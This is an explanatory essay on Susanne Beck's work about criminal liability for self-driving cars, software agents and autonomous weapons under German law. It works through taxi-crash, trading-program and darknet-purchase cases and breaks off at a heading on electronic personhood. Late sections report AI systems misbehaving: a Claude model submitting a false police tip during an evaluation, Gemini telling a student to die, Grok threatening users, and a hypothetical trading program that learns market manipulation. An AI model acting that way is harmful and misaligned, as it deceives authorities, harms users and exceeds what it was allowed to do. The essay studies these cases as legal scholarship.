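# Susanne Beck on self-driving cars, software agents and autonomous weapons in criminal law

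## Beck's 2017 chapter and the criminal-law concepts it tests

*Google Cars, Software Agents, Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a book chapter by the German criminal lawyer Susanne Beck, is about criminal responsibility for harm that machines cause while people have little or no direct control over them. The "Google cars" of the title are self-driving cars. Software agents are programs without a body that make decisions and act for someone, as trading programs do on a stock exchange. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention.

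German criminal law punishes individual people for their own wrongdoing. After an ordinary car crash, the police know whose conduct to examine. If software was steering, they may find a programmer, a manufacturer, a seller, an owner and a passenger, none of whom clearly committed a crime. Then either someone is blamed for a machine's decision or nobody is. Lawyers disagree about which outcome is worse and how far existing legal concepts can avoid both.

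### Origins and structure of the chapter

Beck has been professor of criminal law, criminal procedure, comparative law and legal philosophy at the University of Hanover since 2013, according to her biography on the Silbersalz Festival website. She has worked on robotics and law for more than a decade and edits the Nomos book series *Robotik und Recht* with the Würzburg criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf.

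The chapter is on pages 227 to 251 of *Robotics, Autonomics, and the Law*, volume 14 in that series, edited by Hilgendorf and Seidel (2017). The volume grew out of a workshop in Munich in summer 2016, where specialists compared the law on autonomous systems in Germany and the rest of Europe, Japan, Korea, China and the United States. It was backed by AUTONOMICS for Industry 4.0, a German economics ministry technology programme in which more than 100 partners from business and research worked on networked, automated production.

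Uwe Seidel's opening contribution shows how unsettled the question was in that circle. He writes that concepts such as causation will often need fundamental rethinking, but one page later he assures companies that the foundations of the legal system can stay as they are and that nobody needs "legislation 4.0". These views are hard to reconcile, at least in criminal law, where causation is one of the foundations.

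Beck's 2017 chapter is probably a translation or reworking of an essay of hers that begins on page 9 of Beck, Meier and Momsen (2015), *Cybercrime und Cyberinvestigations*, volume 6 in the same series. Roger Fabry translated most of the texts in the 2017 volume, so the chapter may well have existed in German first. Beck later cites the essay on automation, meaningful human control over machines and a possible readjustment of criminal law. Her citations run to page 33, so the essay has at least 25 pages, and the chapter has 25. The match is unconfirmed because the library record for the 2015 volume gives no chapter titles and Beck's citations omit the essay's title.

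The chapter is not open access, so the outline below follows the publisher's contents list, and the account of Beck's views draws on two of her later texts. These are *Robotics and Criminal Law*, in Hilgendorf and Feldle's *Digitization and the Law* (2018), and a journal article, *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* (2020), on how digitalisation and learning systems diffuse criminal responsibility. Her views in the 2017 chapter may differ from those in the later texts.

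The contents list for *Robotics, Autonomics, and the Law* gives the following order.

| Part | Headings on the list |
|---|---|
| A | Introduction |
| B | I. Networking of People with Embodied Machines; II. Networking of Autonomous Machines |
| C | I. With Human Involvement; II. Without Human Involvement |
| D | I. [no heading], subdivided into 1. Machines as Weapons, Tools or Instruments for Committing Crimes; 2. Duties of Care When Remotely Controlling a Robot; 3. Problems with Evidence. II. Autonomous Machines |
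| E | I. With Human Involvement; II. Machines |
| F | I. With Human Involvement; II. Autonomous Machines |
| G | Conclusions |

The main headings of parts B to F are missing, so the list does not show where Beck discusses the cars, the software agents or the weapons. She starts with networking, which Hilgendorf and Seidel regarded as the main legal novelty of the ministry's programme, and separates people who work with embodied machines from machines that work with one another. She then keeps dividing the material by whether a human being is involved.

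Part D has the most subdivisions, and its headings start with familiar legal issues. A man who uses a robot arm to crush an enemy's hand is an ordinary offender with an unusual tool. If he steers the arm from another room and injures a colleague through inattention, the issue is his duty of care. Evidence is a harder problem. Beck explains in her 2020 article that nobody can reconstruct afterwards what a learning machine based a decision on, and that investigators often cannot prove whether the programmer, the producer or the user made a mistake.

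### The German test for criminal liability

An accident without any robot shows how the test works. A courier driving a van through a town picks up a phone to read a message and hits a woman on a pedestrian crossing, breaking her leg.

German lawyers would examine this in several steps, though they do not all agree on the order. Beck sets aside the dispute over where each element of negligence belongs. Kızılırmak's *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Würzburg dissertation that Hilgendorf supervised, covers causation first, then intent and negligence, then permissible risk, and then cases with several participants.

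All of this first requires a human act. For Beck, there is no act when the person's will does not and cannot control the behaviour. The courier with the phone therefore acts in this sense, but a courier who has a first seizure at the wheel without warning does not.

Causation comes next. An act causes a result if the result would not have happened without it, and without the courier's driving the woman would have crossed the road unhurt. This test is very broad, because it also covers the company that built the van and the friend who sent the message. The remaining steps narrow down who can be held responsible.

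The courier did not act with intent. In German law, intent requires at least that an offender sees the harm as a real possibility and accepts it, and the courier did not think about pedestrians at all. That leaves negligence, which means causing a foreseeable and avoidable harm by failing to take the care the law requires. The German Criminal Code punishes negligence only where it expressly says so, as it does for bodily injury. Many other offences require intent.

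The duty of care is the standard of caution that the law demands of a person in a given role. Beck measures it by the conduct expected of a reasonable person from the same social circle. Traffic rules specify much of this duty for drivers, including a ban on holding a phone. The principle of reliance limits the duty by normally allowing a person to trust others to do their own part properly. For example, a driver with a green light need not assume that cross traffic will run the red one.

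In technical fields, courts can look to the standards of bodies such as ISO and its German counterpart, DIN. In her 2018 chapter, Beck accepts these standards only as indicators. Few existed for the relevant areas of robotics, their drafters generally had civil liability in mind, and economic interests influence what the drafters write. Beck reports that most researchers and producers nevertheless believe they have acted legally if they comply with the standards. On her account they may be wrong, because a criminal court must also consider what society expects.

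The harm must also have been foreseeable. Any driver knows that people use pedestrian crossings, so it does not matter that the courier could not foresee this particular woman or fracture. Beck argues that with learning machines, it matters a great deal how specifically the harm must be foreseeable. As a system becomes more autonomous and dangerous, it is easier to predict that it will hurt someone at some point but harder to predict how. In 2018 she left open whether the general prediction is enough. By 2020 she was warning that, if it were, anyone who made or used such a system would run a very high risk of prosecution.

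The concept of permissible risk deals with part of that worry. A permissible risk is a danger that society accepts because the activity creating it is beneficial, so creating that danger with due care is not wrongful. Motor traffic is the standard case, since driving is lawful even though everyone knows that traffic will kill people next year. If the courier had been watching the road and travelling at a proper speed when the woman ran out from behind a parked lorry, she would still have been injured, but the courier would have committed no offence. The courier went beyond the permitted risk by using the phone.

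Nobody has yet settled where the boundary lies for new technologies. Beck wants an open public debate about it and says the answer should depend on who benefits from the system, how well the people involved can control it, and whether they have used every conceivable means of reducing the danger. She would allow less risk to bystanders than to people who chose to deal with the machine. Kızılırmak points out a drawback of the doctrine, that nobody may be liable for a harm within the permitted range.

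A careless act that causes harm is not enough for criminal liability without attribution, the legal step that makes the harm count as a particular person's doing. Beck asks whether the result appears as that person's "work". The broken leg does, because the phone ban exists to prevent that kind of injury. If the woman died in a hospital fire the same night, the courier would be a cause of her death, since she would otherwise have been at home, but no court should attribute the death to the courier. Beck notes that this step reflects the prevailing view among scholars, and she considers it one of the decisive points once a machine shares in the decision.

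The last step is personal blame, which German lawyers call guilt (*Schuld*). It requires that the individual, with his or her abilities and in that situation, could have recognised the wrong and avoided it. Nothing suggests that a healthy adult with a driving licence could not. Beck's general rule is that society cannot expect people to do more than they are able to. She thinks this may excuse researchers and programmers whose entire professional community believes that meeting the technical standards is enough, because an unavoidable mistake about the law can exclude liability. The courier has no such excuse and is guilty of negligent bodily injury.

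### Why criminal law cannot do without fault

The woman will also want compensation, which she would seek under civil law. Under the general rule of the German Civil Code, as Seidel explains in Hilgendorf and Seidel, she would have to prove that the courier caused the injury wilfully or negligently. But legislators long ago made railway operators and the keepers of motor vehicles liable regardless of fault, and Hilgendorf, in his introduction to the 2018 volume, thinks this has worked well. The courier firm that keeps the van would therefore owe compensation even if its driver had done everything right, and its insurer would pay.

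This is acceptable because damages shift a loss from one party to another. A legislator can reasonably make whoever profits from a dangerous thing bear its costs, which that party can then spread through insurance premiums. Beck lists several ways to do this for robots. The law could make one party, such as the user, generally liable, or society could bear the damage where robots are socially useful. The people behind the robot could also form a new legal entity, an idea close to the proposals for electronic personhood.

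When a court convicts a defendant, it declares to the defendant and everyone else that he or she should have acted differently. If the defendant is the blameless keeper of a van, that declaration is false. An insurer also cannot serve a sentence on the defendant's behalf. Beck similarly writes in her 2018 chapter that participants can prepare for financial liability by insuring themselves or pooling payments, whereas in criminal law each is responsible for his or her own actions. In 2020 she ties individual responsibility to the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the German constitution, and concludes that a criminal law without individual responsibility would be very hard to reconcile with the German legal system. She assigns insurance schemes and collective liability to civil and public law.

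Beck also resists the idea that criminal law should withdraw from the field and leave injured people to claim compensation. Compensation may not fully make up for what the victim has suffered, and it does little to restore public confidence that the violated rule still holds. Criminal judgments communicate such rules with a force that civil judgments lack, and if they disappeared, something else would have to serve that purpose. Criminal law also has a practical use. Hilgendorf and Seidel observe that injured parties often turn to it simply to secure evidence. A person with no access to a manufacturer's records has good reason to want a public prosecutor to investigate.

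### Diffusion of responsibility

Throughout her work on machines, Beck returns to a problem she calls diffusion of responsibility, in which responsibility spreads over so many people and machines that a court can no longer clearly hold any individual to account. In the 2018 chapter she writes that when an autonomous machine has injured someone, it is "almost impossible to pinpoint one individual" who is criminally responsible.

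People can produce this effect without a learning machine. Beck's 2020 article gives the example of a man who posts a bare-chested photograph on Instagram and receives countless mocking comments. Each commenter adds only a little and can say that everyone else wrote something similar, but the man suffers from the comments' combined effect. An attack that floods a website with requests until it collapses has the same structure. Beck does not think this poses a new problem for attribution. She compares it to other forms of collective action and says much the same about the many people involved in making any complicated device.

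The machine's part in the decision is new. In her slides *Intelligent Agents and the Law* (2018), Beck describes a radiologist who chooses the wrong diagnosis from a program's suggestions and so causes the wrong treatment. The radiologist made the final choice, but Beck says elsewhere that such systems discard some options in advance and that their suggestions bias the person choosing among the rest. Time pressure can make matters worse. She reports that Facebook employees had three seconds to decide whether a post was hate speech, and saw it without context. These people are humans in the loop, meaning that they supervise a machine or confirm its decisions before or while it acts, as a drone pilot may do. Beck objects to blaming them for every error merely because they acted last.

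Diffusion of responsibility can therefore defeat a prosecution at more than one step of the test. Prosecutors may be unable to prove that anyone breached a duty of care. If they can, the injury may still not be attributable to that person, or the person may have had too little choice to deserve blame. Beck accepts that in some cases a participant will demonstrably have made a mistake, but she expects these cases to remain the exception. She argues this from doctrine and gives no count of cases. She also notes that, before the test is applied, investigations into collective events usually single out a few participants, sometimes because the evidence against them is easiest to obtain and sometimes for publicity.

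## Self-driving cars and the limits of negligence

To charge someone with negligent injury after a crash, a prosecutor must first show what caused the crash. Kızılırmak cites page 243 of Beck's 2017 chapter on why this is difficult with AI systems. Their complexity improves performance, but together with opacity it makes causes much harder to establish afterwards. The citation comes in a discussion of production chains whose main example is a self-driving car, though the point applies to all AI systems. Beck's 2020 article is the best text on a concrete accident.

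### A taxi, a film and a white lorry

In Beck's example, a manufacturer employs a programmer to work on its self-driving cars. The approval authority examines one of the cars, which then goes to a keeper, the person or firm that runs it as a taxi. During a trip, the driver relies on the car and watches a film. A white lorry is standing across the road with the sun shining on its tarpaulin, and the car's sensors do not react. The programmer had never thought of this possibility. The car hits the lorry, bounces off and badly injures a pedestrian on the pavement.

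The example resembles a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Kızılırmak recounts that the car's system failed to distinguish a white truck from a brightly lit sky. Beck uses her version to illustrate the legal problems and does not decide whether each person involved is liable. Her general arguments and those of other authors can still be used to test a charge against each person.

### The programmer

Writing the software is plainly a human act, but causation is less certain because the failure may lie in a sensor from another company, in the training data or in how the parts worked together. Software firms usually keep records of who wrote which line of code, and Kızılırmak notes that investigators can use them to trace a mistake. These records help less when the system learned the faulty behaviour from data.

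If the prosecution can prove causation, it must then show that the harm was foreseeable. The programmer's failure to think of sunlight on a tarpaulin is not in itself a defence, because overlooking a danger can be negligent. Beck left open whether it is enough to foresee that a self-driving car will injure someone at some point.

In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) describe two opposite conclusions that a lawyer might draw from the same unpredictability. One is that the people behind the machine are not liable because it acts on its own. The other is that they are liable for all the harm it does because they can foresee any harm it might do. The authors reject the first by comparing the robot to a tiger that a zoo manager lets out of its cage. The manager cannot escape liability for the deaths that follow by pointing out that tigers are uncontrollable,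 because that is the reason for keeping the cage shut. A robot's unpredictability likewise creates duties of care.

Kızılırmak also uses the tiger example and answers Beck's question. Only the general kind of accident must be foreseeable, not its details. A collision is a typical risk of a self-driving car, even if nobody could predict that the car would fail to pick out a white truck against a bright sky. It would be different if the driving software malfunctioned and broke into a bank's computers.

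On this view, the charge against the programmer passes the test of foreseeability. Beck worried that a charge against almost anyone who builds self-driving cars would pass it too. Foreseeability can then no longer separate careful programmers from careless ones, so the duty of care has to distinguish them.

Because a careful programmer looks for dangers that are not yet known, Kızılırmak prefers to ask whether a risk was recognisable. This test includes a duty to research what might go wrong. Each publicised accident raises the standard for the next product, but courts must judge the programmer by what was recognisable at the time, because hindsight would turn negligence into liability without fault. After the 2016 crash, a programmer responsible for detecting obstacles could hardly claim that nobody thinks of white lorries in bright light, though that defence would have been much stronger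 in 2015. Kızılırmak also limits developers' duties to their own expertise and professional responsibilities, so a negligence charge fails if testing the sensors in sunlight was a colleague's job.

Attribution is the remaining obstacle. Beck asks whether the machine's part in a decision may by itself break the link between a person's conduct and the injury. Gless and colleagues give two reasons against a general rule that it does. A car that suddenly swerves onto the pavement may seem to have acted on its own when the real cause was careless programming. And since nobody can punish the car, the rule would leave no one responsible, even for serious harm.

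Their first reason is better than their second, because the lack of anyone else to punish does not show that the programmer is responsible for the injury. Beck's argument is mainly about a person who decides together with a machine, as a user does, so it applies less strongly to a programmer who made the mistake before the taxi set off.

### The manufacturer and its suppliers

Germany does not impose criminal punishment on companies. Gless and colleagues note that the authorities can fine a company if one of its responsible agents commits an offence on its behalf, but they can bring criminal charges only against individual managers or employees.

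Before a car goes on sale, the producer must make sure that it meets current scientific and technical standards and has been adequately tested for safety. Afterwards the producer must follow customers' reports and react at once to accidents, if necessary by warning owners, recalling cars or ending sales. If a new model malfunctions in isolated cases, and neither misuse nor outside interference explains them, the producer must look for the cause. If reprogramming does not solve the problem, the producer must take the car off the market. A manager who knows of the danger and leaves the car on sale may even be liable for intentional injury.

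If managers had received earlier reports of the sensors failing to detect lorries, the case against them would therefore be strong. Beck mentions no such reports in her example, so the prosecution would have to find fault with the design or the testing.

Kızılırmak argues that a manufacturer may be negligent in its choice of sensors if it relies on cameras alone and the accident would not have happened with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Saving money or improving the car's looks would be no excuse. In a hypothetical case where cameras made a car 90 per cent safer than a human driver and further sensors would raise the figure to 95 per cent, Kızılırmak would require the further sensors. The evidence for the danger is a *Wall Street Journal* documentary, according to which Tesla had reported more than 1,000 crashes to US regulators since 2021, hundreds of them with its Autopilot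 system active. In 31 crashes the car did not stop or yield for an obstacle. These counts do not show how often such failures occur per kilometre or how many of the crashes lidar would have prevented.

Beck would ask for less, arguing that once society accepts a technology and some danger to bystanders, the law cannot demand disproportionate safeguards from manufacturers and users. Yet one of her criteria for permissible risk is whether those involved have done everything conceivable to reduce the danger. She does not say in her article which consideration takes priority when a better sensor exists but is expensive. The answer could decide whether a manager is guilty in the taxi case.

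The number of contributors complicates the charge further. Under the principle of reliance, as Kızılırmak applies it, a car maker may trust a supplier's chips after reasonable testing and need not examine each one, but it may not sell the finished car without any inspection. Within the company, managers may rely on employees whom they have properly chosen, instructed and supervised. Germany's Federal Court of Justice made clear in a case about a harmful leather spray that directors cannot escape responsibility simply by dividing the business into departments.

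Several people can therefore be guilty of causing the same injury, each through their own carelessness. Kızılırmak concludes that the division of labour in a company multiplies individual responsibility. This usefully corrects Beck's view that responsibility diminishes as more people take part. Her view does hold where everyone worked with due care and the harm came only from the combination of their contributions, so that no charge of negligence succeeds.

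### The approval authority and the keeper

Beck lists the researcher, programmer, manufacturer, seller and user as possible defendants, but not the officials who approved the car. In her example the officials examined the car, and nothing suggests that they skipped a test or ignored a warning, so a charge against them would fail for lack of a breach of duty. Their approval does not by itself clear the manufacturer. Kızılırmak treats compliance with official requirements as a sign that a producer took due care, but says a court must still check whether it did so in the individual case.

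Kızılırmak argues that an inquiry into liability should start with the act of introducing an autonomous system with its known risks. For a self-driving car, that act is the keeper's decision to put it into service. Kızılırmak compares the keeper to a mother who smothers her baby in her sleep. She has no control at that moment, so a court looks at the precautions she took before falling asleep. Likewise, someone who hands a task to a machine cannot defend himself merely by saying that he was no longer in control.

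This is a good reply to the claim that a crash without a driver involves no relevant human act. But it does not yet show negligence, because a keeper who puts an approved and well-maintained taxi on the road has done something the law allows. The charge would need a further fault, such as ignoring a recall or failing to clean a sensor, and Beck's example contains none.

### The driver as the human in the loop

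In Beck's view, a user who sleeps while the car performs every driving function is not driving. The same reasoning applies to the taxi driver who watched a film while the car drove into a lorry. Although he looks the easiest to convict, he could be guilty only of an omission, and only if the law required him to intervene.

Beck objects to assuming such a duty merely because a person was present. People use these machines to make up for their own slowness and lack of information. If the user remained criminally liable for every wrong decision, he would have to check everything, and the machine would not relieve him of any work. Constant attention is also harder after a long period of passivity than while steering. She cites an estimate that a driver who only supervises a largely self-driving car needs 6 to 26 seconds to take over in an emergency. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers roughly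 80 to 360 metres in that time.

The abstract of Beck's lecture *Autonomous Systems and Criminal Law* (2019) gives a taxi driver as an example of a human in the loop who did not decide to use the system. In Hilgendorf and Feldle, she adds that his job may depend on using it and that he may not understand it well enough. She thinks convicting him could be unjust.

Kızılırmak largely shares this concern and warns that manufacturers could escape responsibility while partly passive drivers become scapegoats. Beck argues convincingly that a driver who has no time to react is not negligent, because the law cannot demand the impossible. This argument applies to a driver who was watching the road and reacted too late, but it does not obviously apply to one who chose to watch a film, even if his employer chose the car.

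In Hilgendorf and Feldle, Beck finds it hardly plausible for a driver to say that he relied on the car, as drivers rely on one another, while such machines remain unknown and unpredictable. Others would extend the principle of reliance to a machine as long as there are no warnings or signs of malfunction. Kızılırmak sees some sense in trusting a system that has always worked, but points out that people tend to stop checking such systems and that drivers still have express duties to monitor them.

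Whether watching the film breached the driver's duty therefore depends on the kind of car. If it had only an assistance system that needs constant supervision, the driver was careless, but the prosecution would still have to prove that a watchful driver could have prevented the collision. That is plausible if the lorry was visible from far away on a straight road, and doubtful if it stood just beyond a bend.

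### German traffic law since 2017

In 2017, the year Beck's chapter appeared, the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to let a driver turn away from the traffic while a highly or fully automated system is driving. The driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts it, or when it is obvious from the circumstances that the system can no longer be used as intended. The person who switches the system on still counts as the driver.

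These rules support Beck's view that using such a system must bring some relief, but they do not settle her example. The sensors did not react to the lorry, so the car presumably gave no warning, and the danger was obvious only to someone looking at the road. Kızılırmak reports criticism of this tension between the right to look away and the duty to remain watchful, and proposes that drivers be ready to respond to warnings and to any danger they perceive. A driver absorbed in a film might be ready to respond to warnings and still miss the lorry.

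A further amendment in 2021 allowed driverless cars in approved operating areas. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch off the driving system remotely and to approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. The keeper must maintain the car, and the manufacturer's duties include protecting it against cyberattacks. In a driverless version of Beck's taxi, a charge against the supervisor would probably fail too if the car never signalled a problem. The inquiry would then move back to the manufacturer and the keeper.

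The EU's AI Act may add to the duties of care. Kızılırmak argues that breaching the Act's rules on risk management or human oversight could support a charge of negligence under national law, although compliance would not guarantee an acquittal. The Act affects cars mostly indirectly, because it leaves vehicles largely to the EU's separate approval rules.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Kızılırmak attributes the crash to the test driver's inattention, software errors and the pedestrian's lack of caution. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It also found that the driver had been distracted by a phone, and criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision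 of test drivers.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

The only person convicted was the human in the loop, as Beck would have feared. American law allows companies to be punished, so a rule like Germany's cannot explain the result. But the case supports her less than it first appears to. Uber employed the driver specifically to watch an unfinished system, whereas a finished self-driving taxi is meant to make watching unnecessary. The Safety Board also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, although 5.6 seconds is slightly less than the shortest takeover time Beck cites. Her range of takeover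 times is therefore a poor substitute for evidence about the particular driver and road.

### Harm without a culprit

If everyone in the taxi case took due care, the court cannot convict anyone for the pedestrian's serious injury. Beck considers letting society bear the damage, holding liable only a party who provably made a mistake, or making the user generally liable. She says in Hilgendorf and Feldle that the law already takes the last approach to parking sensors, citing a 2007 Munich court decision.

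These proposals are about who pays. For criminal law, Beck relies on permissible risk. Anyone who kept to the conditions society had agreed on for using a machine would not be criminally responsible for accidents that still happened.

Gless and colleagues reach a similar result by lowering the duty of care. Producers would have to use the best available knowledge and technology to build, test and monitor their robots. If a robot still caused harm because of what it had learned, the law would attribute that harm to society, which had agreed to accept the risk. They justify this by the machine's benefits, so they would be stricter with a robot toy than with a car that might reduce road deaths. In 2014, 3,377 people died on German roads, mostly because of human error. Gless and colleagues would rather limit the duty of care than call the injury justified, since it would be hard to tell a victim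 that he must rightfully suffer it.

The disagreement with Beck is therefore smaller than it first seemed. Both sides would leave some injuries unpunished, but only under strict conditions. The critics have the better account of programmers and manufacturers, because it allows a court to examine their care without first deciding whether a learning machine has broken the chain of attribution. Their account is less helpful in judging the taxi driver. Gless and colleagues use "operator" for the producer, programmer or owner. They think traditional doctrine can more easily settle when a person on board must take over, but the dispute over the film suggests that this was optimistic.

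Beck also looks for ways to adapt criminal law, because she does not want it to withdraw altogether. She suggests examining different forms of cooperation between people and machines to find out when a person still has meaningful control. More radically, criminal liability might attach to creating a dangerous situation, or to a position of power, instead of to a specific act. She leaves that change to the legislature because it would require a new construction of criminal responsibility. Kızılırmak discusses a more limited reform, an endangerment offence for placing dangerous products on the market. It could apply to a manufacturer's decision to sell an unsafe car even if nobody could prove which defect had injured the pedestrian.

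## Software agents and offences that require intent

Beck's 2017 chapter probably deals with software agents under the heading "Networking of Autonomous Machines", because the heading before it covers only embodied machines. In her 2020 article, Beck writes that only software agents can still decide fast enough for high-speed trading. If a trader had to confirm every order, the program would lose its speed, so no human is involved when it buys or sells.

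Suppose a bank tells a learning program to make as much profit as possible. After some weeks of trial and error, the program starts placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. The orders push the price up, the bank sells at the higher price, and other investors lose money. A prosecutor might easily find someone who was careless, such as a developer who skipped the tests that would have exposed the pattern. But German law treats market manipulation as a crime only if it is intentional, and gross carelessness can lead at most to an administrative fine.

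In the taxi case, the offence of negligent injury was available, but it was hard to connect a person to it. The trading program may be easier to connect to a person, but no negligence offence covers what it did. Beck says little about this difference in her later texts. In Hilgendorf and Feldle, she notes that the people behind a machine will usually have no intent about its specific action, and then discusses negligence for cases in which the machine injures someone, which leaves out harm to markets, data and reputations.

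### Harm that is criminal only if intended

Kızılırmak gives property damage, data offences and insult as examples of harm that German law does not punish when someone causes it carelessly. If a self-learning program breaks into a computer system or illegally passes on personal data, its developer has probably committed no offence, although the injured party may still be able to claim damages. In *Guilty Robots?*, Simmler and Markwalder (2018) mention systems whose behaviour nobody can trace to a single programming step, such as social bots that defame people and trading algorithms that violate financial market laws.

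The gap in criminal liability depends on the kind of harm, not on the program's lack of a body. If a diagnostic program fails to detect a tumour and the patient dies, prosecutors can consider negligent killing, as they would after a fatal car crash.

In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up abusive language from the people who talked to it. Kızılırmak argues that every developer has known since then that a chatbot learning from the public may do this, and that releasing one without safeguards would now be a design flaw. A developer who ignores this risk is as careless as a car maker who ignores a publicised crash, but insulting someone through carelessness is not a crime.

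Parliament can close such gaps by creating new offences. Hilgendorf recalls in his introduction to the 2018 volume that most German lawyers did not regard deleting data as criminal damage, so parliament created separate data offences in 1986. Parliament could also add negligent forms of existing offences. Turkish law already punishes negligent espionage. Kızılırmak regards this as a policy choice and notes that criminal law is meant to be a last resort. A general offence of careless data damage would also apply to an office worker who deletes the wrong folder.

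### When someone does have intent

The case is much simpler if the bank's trader told the program to manipulate the price. The trader is then guilty of manipulation even if the program chose the orders itself, because the person behind the program need only broadly know and want the consequences. Kızılırmak compares this to killing someone with a defective drug, where the killer need not understand how the drug works.

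Intent can also arise later. If a chatbot starts insulting users and the managers responsible for it find out, they have a duty to intervene. Kızılırmak argues that they may be liable for intentional insult if they deliberately let it continue, though a court would still have to establish which individuals in the company were responsible. The same reasoning would apply to a trader who noticed the cancelled orders and left the program running because it was profitable.

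This gives companies an incentive not to monitor their programs, because a manager who never looks at what a program is doing may avoid the knowledge that intent requires. Deliberately looking away is not a complete defence, since a person who suspects the truth and accepts it can still have intent. But prosecutors must prove the suspicion, and an uninterested manager may have had none.

### Proof when agents interact

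The bank's program also trades with other programs. If one sells because another is selling, together they may drive the price down much further than either would have alone. Each program is then a cause of the collapse if the collapse would not have happened without its orders. Kızılırmak therefore sees no new legal problem when two autonomous systems cause harm together. Courts already deal with causes that produce a result only in combination, and they can decide these cases one by one.

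This answers the question of causation but does little to solve Beck's problem of proof, which is already serious with one learning machine. With several machines, investigators must also find out how each responded to the others, and competing firms may own the relevant data.

Germany requires highly automated cars to store certain driving data, and Kızılırmak suggests keeping similar logs for software. EU rules already require high-frequency trading firms to keep time-sequenced records of their orders, including cancelled ones. Investigators may therefore be able to reconstruct a market collapse more precisely than a car crash. Such records can help establish what the programs did, but a charge of market manipulation also requires evidence of what a person knew and wanted.

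That evidence is more likely to be in the instructions that people gave. Kızılırmak contrasts two chatbot incidents. In 2024 a student asked Google's Gemini for help with homework, and it told the student to die. Kızılırmak considers it nearly impossible to identify the exact cause. When xAI's Grok insulted and threatened users for several days in July 2025, the main cause appeared to be a new instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Investigators can question the person who gave such an instruction, but the instruction does not prove that this person expected threats and accepted them.

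Interaction between programs also differs from the online pile-on that Beck uses to explain diffusion of responsibility, because there may be no deliberate human contribution to examine when, for example, trading programs drive down a price together. In the pile-on, each person who mocks the man's photograph writes a comment deliberately, so a prosecutor can at least examine each comment as a separate insult.

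### Committing a crime through another

German law also punishes a person who commits an offence "through another". A man who gets an unsuspecting child to pour poison into someone's drink is guilty as if he had poured it himself. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy would likewise treat some AI systems as innocent agents of whoever controls them. One of his examples is a robot programmed to set fire to a factory at night.

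Kızılırmak rejects this for three reasons. The rule applies when someone controls another's will, for example by deception or by exploiting a lack of understanding, and a program has no will to control. A program also does not act in the criminal-law sense. Lawyers also understand "another" to mean a human being, which excludes animals and companies too. If a surgeon commits an offence using an AI-driven machine, the surgeon is therefore the only person who commits it. The rule could apply if a manufacturer tricked a human user into committing a crime with the system, but the innocent agent would then be the user.

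The first reason depends partly on what a program can do. Some scholars would apply the rule only to highly autonomous systems, others only to simple ones that depend entirely on their user. Kızılırmak sees this disagreement as a sign of confusion about why the rule should apply at all.

The rule would be of little use even if a program did count as "another", because the person in the background must also have intent. Someone who orders a program to burn down a factory is guilty without the rule. The developer who carelessly released the trading program lacks intent, so the rule would not apply.

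Another of Hallevy's models covers a planned crime that leads to an unplanned one. The programmer would be liable for negligence if the second crime was a natural and foreseeable consequence of the first. In Germany this is again possible only if the second offence has a negligent form. Hallevy says the model does not apply if nobody planned a crime.

### The program that bought drugs

In 2014, the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper a weekly budget of 100 dollars in bitcoin. The program chose goods at random on a darknet market, a hidden online marketplace, and had them sent to an art gallery in St. Gallen, Switzerland. One parcel contained ecstasy pills, which the gallery put on display with the other purchases.

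The public prosecutor in St. Gallen seized the exhibits in January 2015, after the show had closed. According to the artists, the authorities returned everything except the ecstasy three months later and dropped the case. The artists said the prosecutor had accepted possession of the drugs as a reasonable way to stimulate public debate. The decision was therefore based on the purpose of the exhibition, and did not establish that people escape liability when a program makes the purchase.

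Kızılırmak mentions the purchase as a possible example of harm that no negligence offence covers, and puts the word "accidentally" in quotation marks. It is a poor example for Germany, where the Narcotics Act punishes even the negligent acquisition of illegal drugs. Intent would probably not be hard to prove. The artists had not chosen the pills, but they had sent a program to buy at random on a market known for selling drugs. If they saw a drug purchase as a real possibility and accepted it, they had intent under German law. Their defence would have to rest on artistic freedom, as it did in Switzerland.

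The program was also far simpler than a modern agent. It picked from a list, so the artists knew fairly well what might happen. Fortune (December 2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* that OpenAI's consumer agents can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. A user who asks such an agent for a birthday present has much less reason to expect an illegal purchase than the artists had.

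### The false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic (October 2026), in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, disclosed unintended actions by its models on real websites and called their impact minimal. Fortune (October 2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

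German law does not govern this incident, but suppose the program had sent the same tip to a German police force. Section 145d of the Criminal Code covers anyone who falsely makes an authority believe that an offence has taken place, or tries to deceive it about who was involved in one. The murders in this case were real, so the section could apply only if the tip was an attempt to deceive the police about who was involved. If the tip accused a particular person, the more serious offence of false accusation in section 164 might apply instead.

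Both offences require the offender to know that the information is false, which is stricter than ordinary intent. An engineer who thought that the model might send false information somewhere, and did not care, could have intent for insult or for altering data, but would not be guilty under section 145d without knowing that the tip was false.

The delay in detection suggests that nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. If so, no employee committed the offence, however careless the test may have been. The company might have prevented the incident by cutting the model off from the live internet, as it later did for all its internal evaluations. Failing to take such a precaution could support a charge of negligent injury after a crash, but it has no criminal consequence here because neither offence has a negligent form.

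There is a good reason not to make careless tips criminal. The police depend on people who report what they believe they saw, and honest witnesses, some of whom will be wrong, might keep quiet if they risked prosecution. That reason does not apply to a company testing a model, so parliament could regulate such tests without deterring witnesses.

### Beck on electronic personhood

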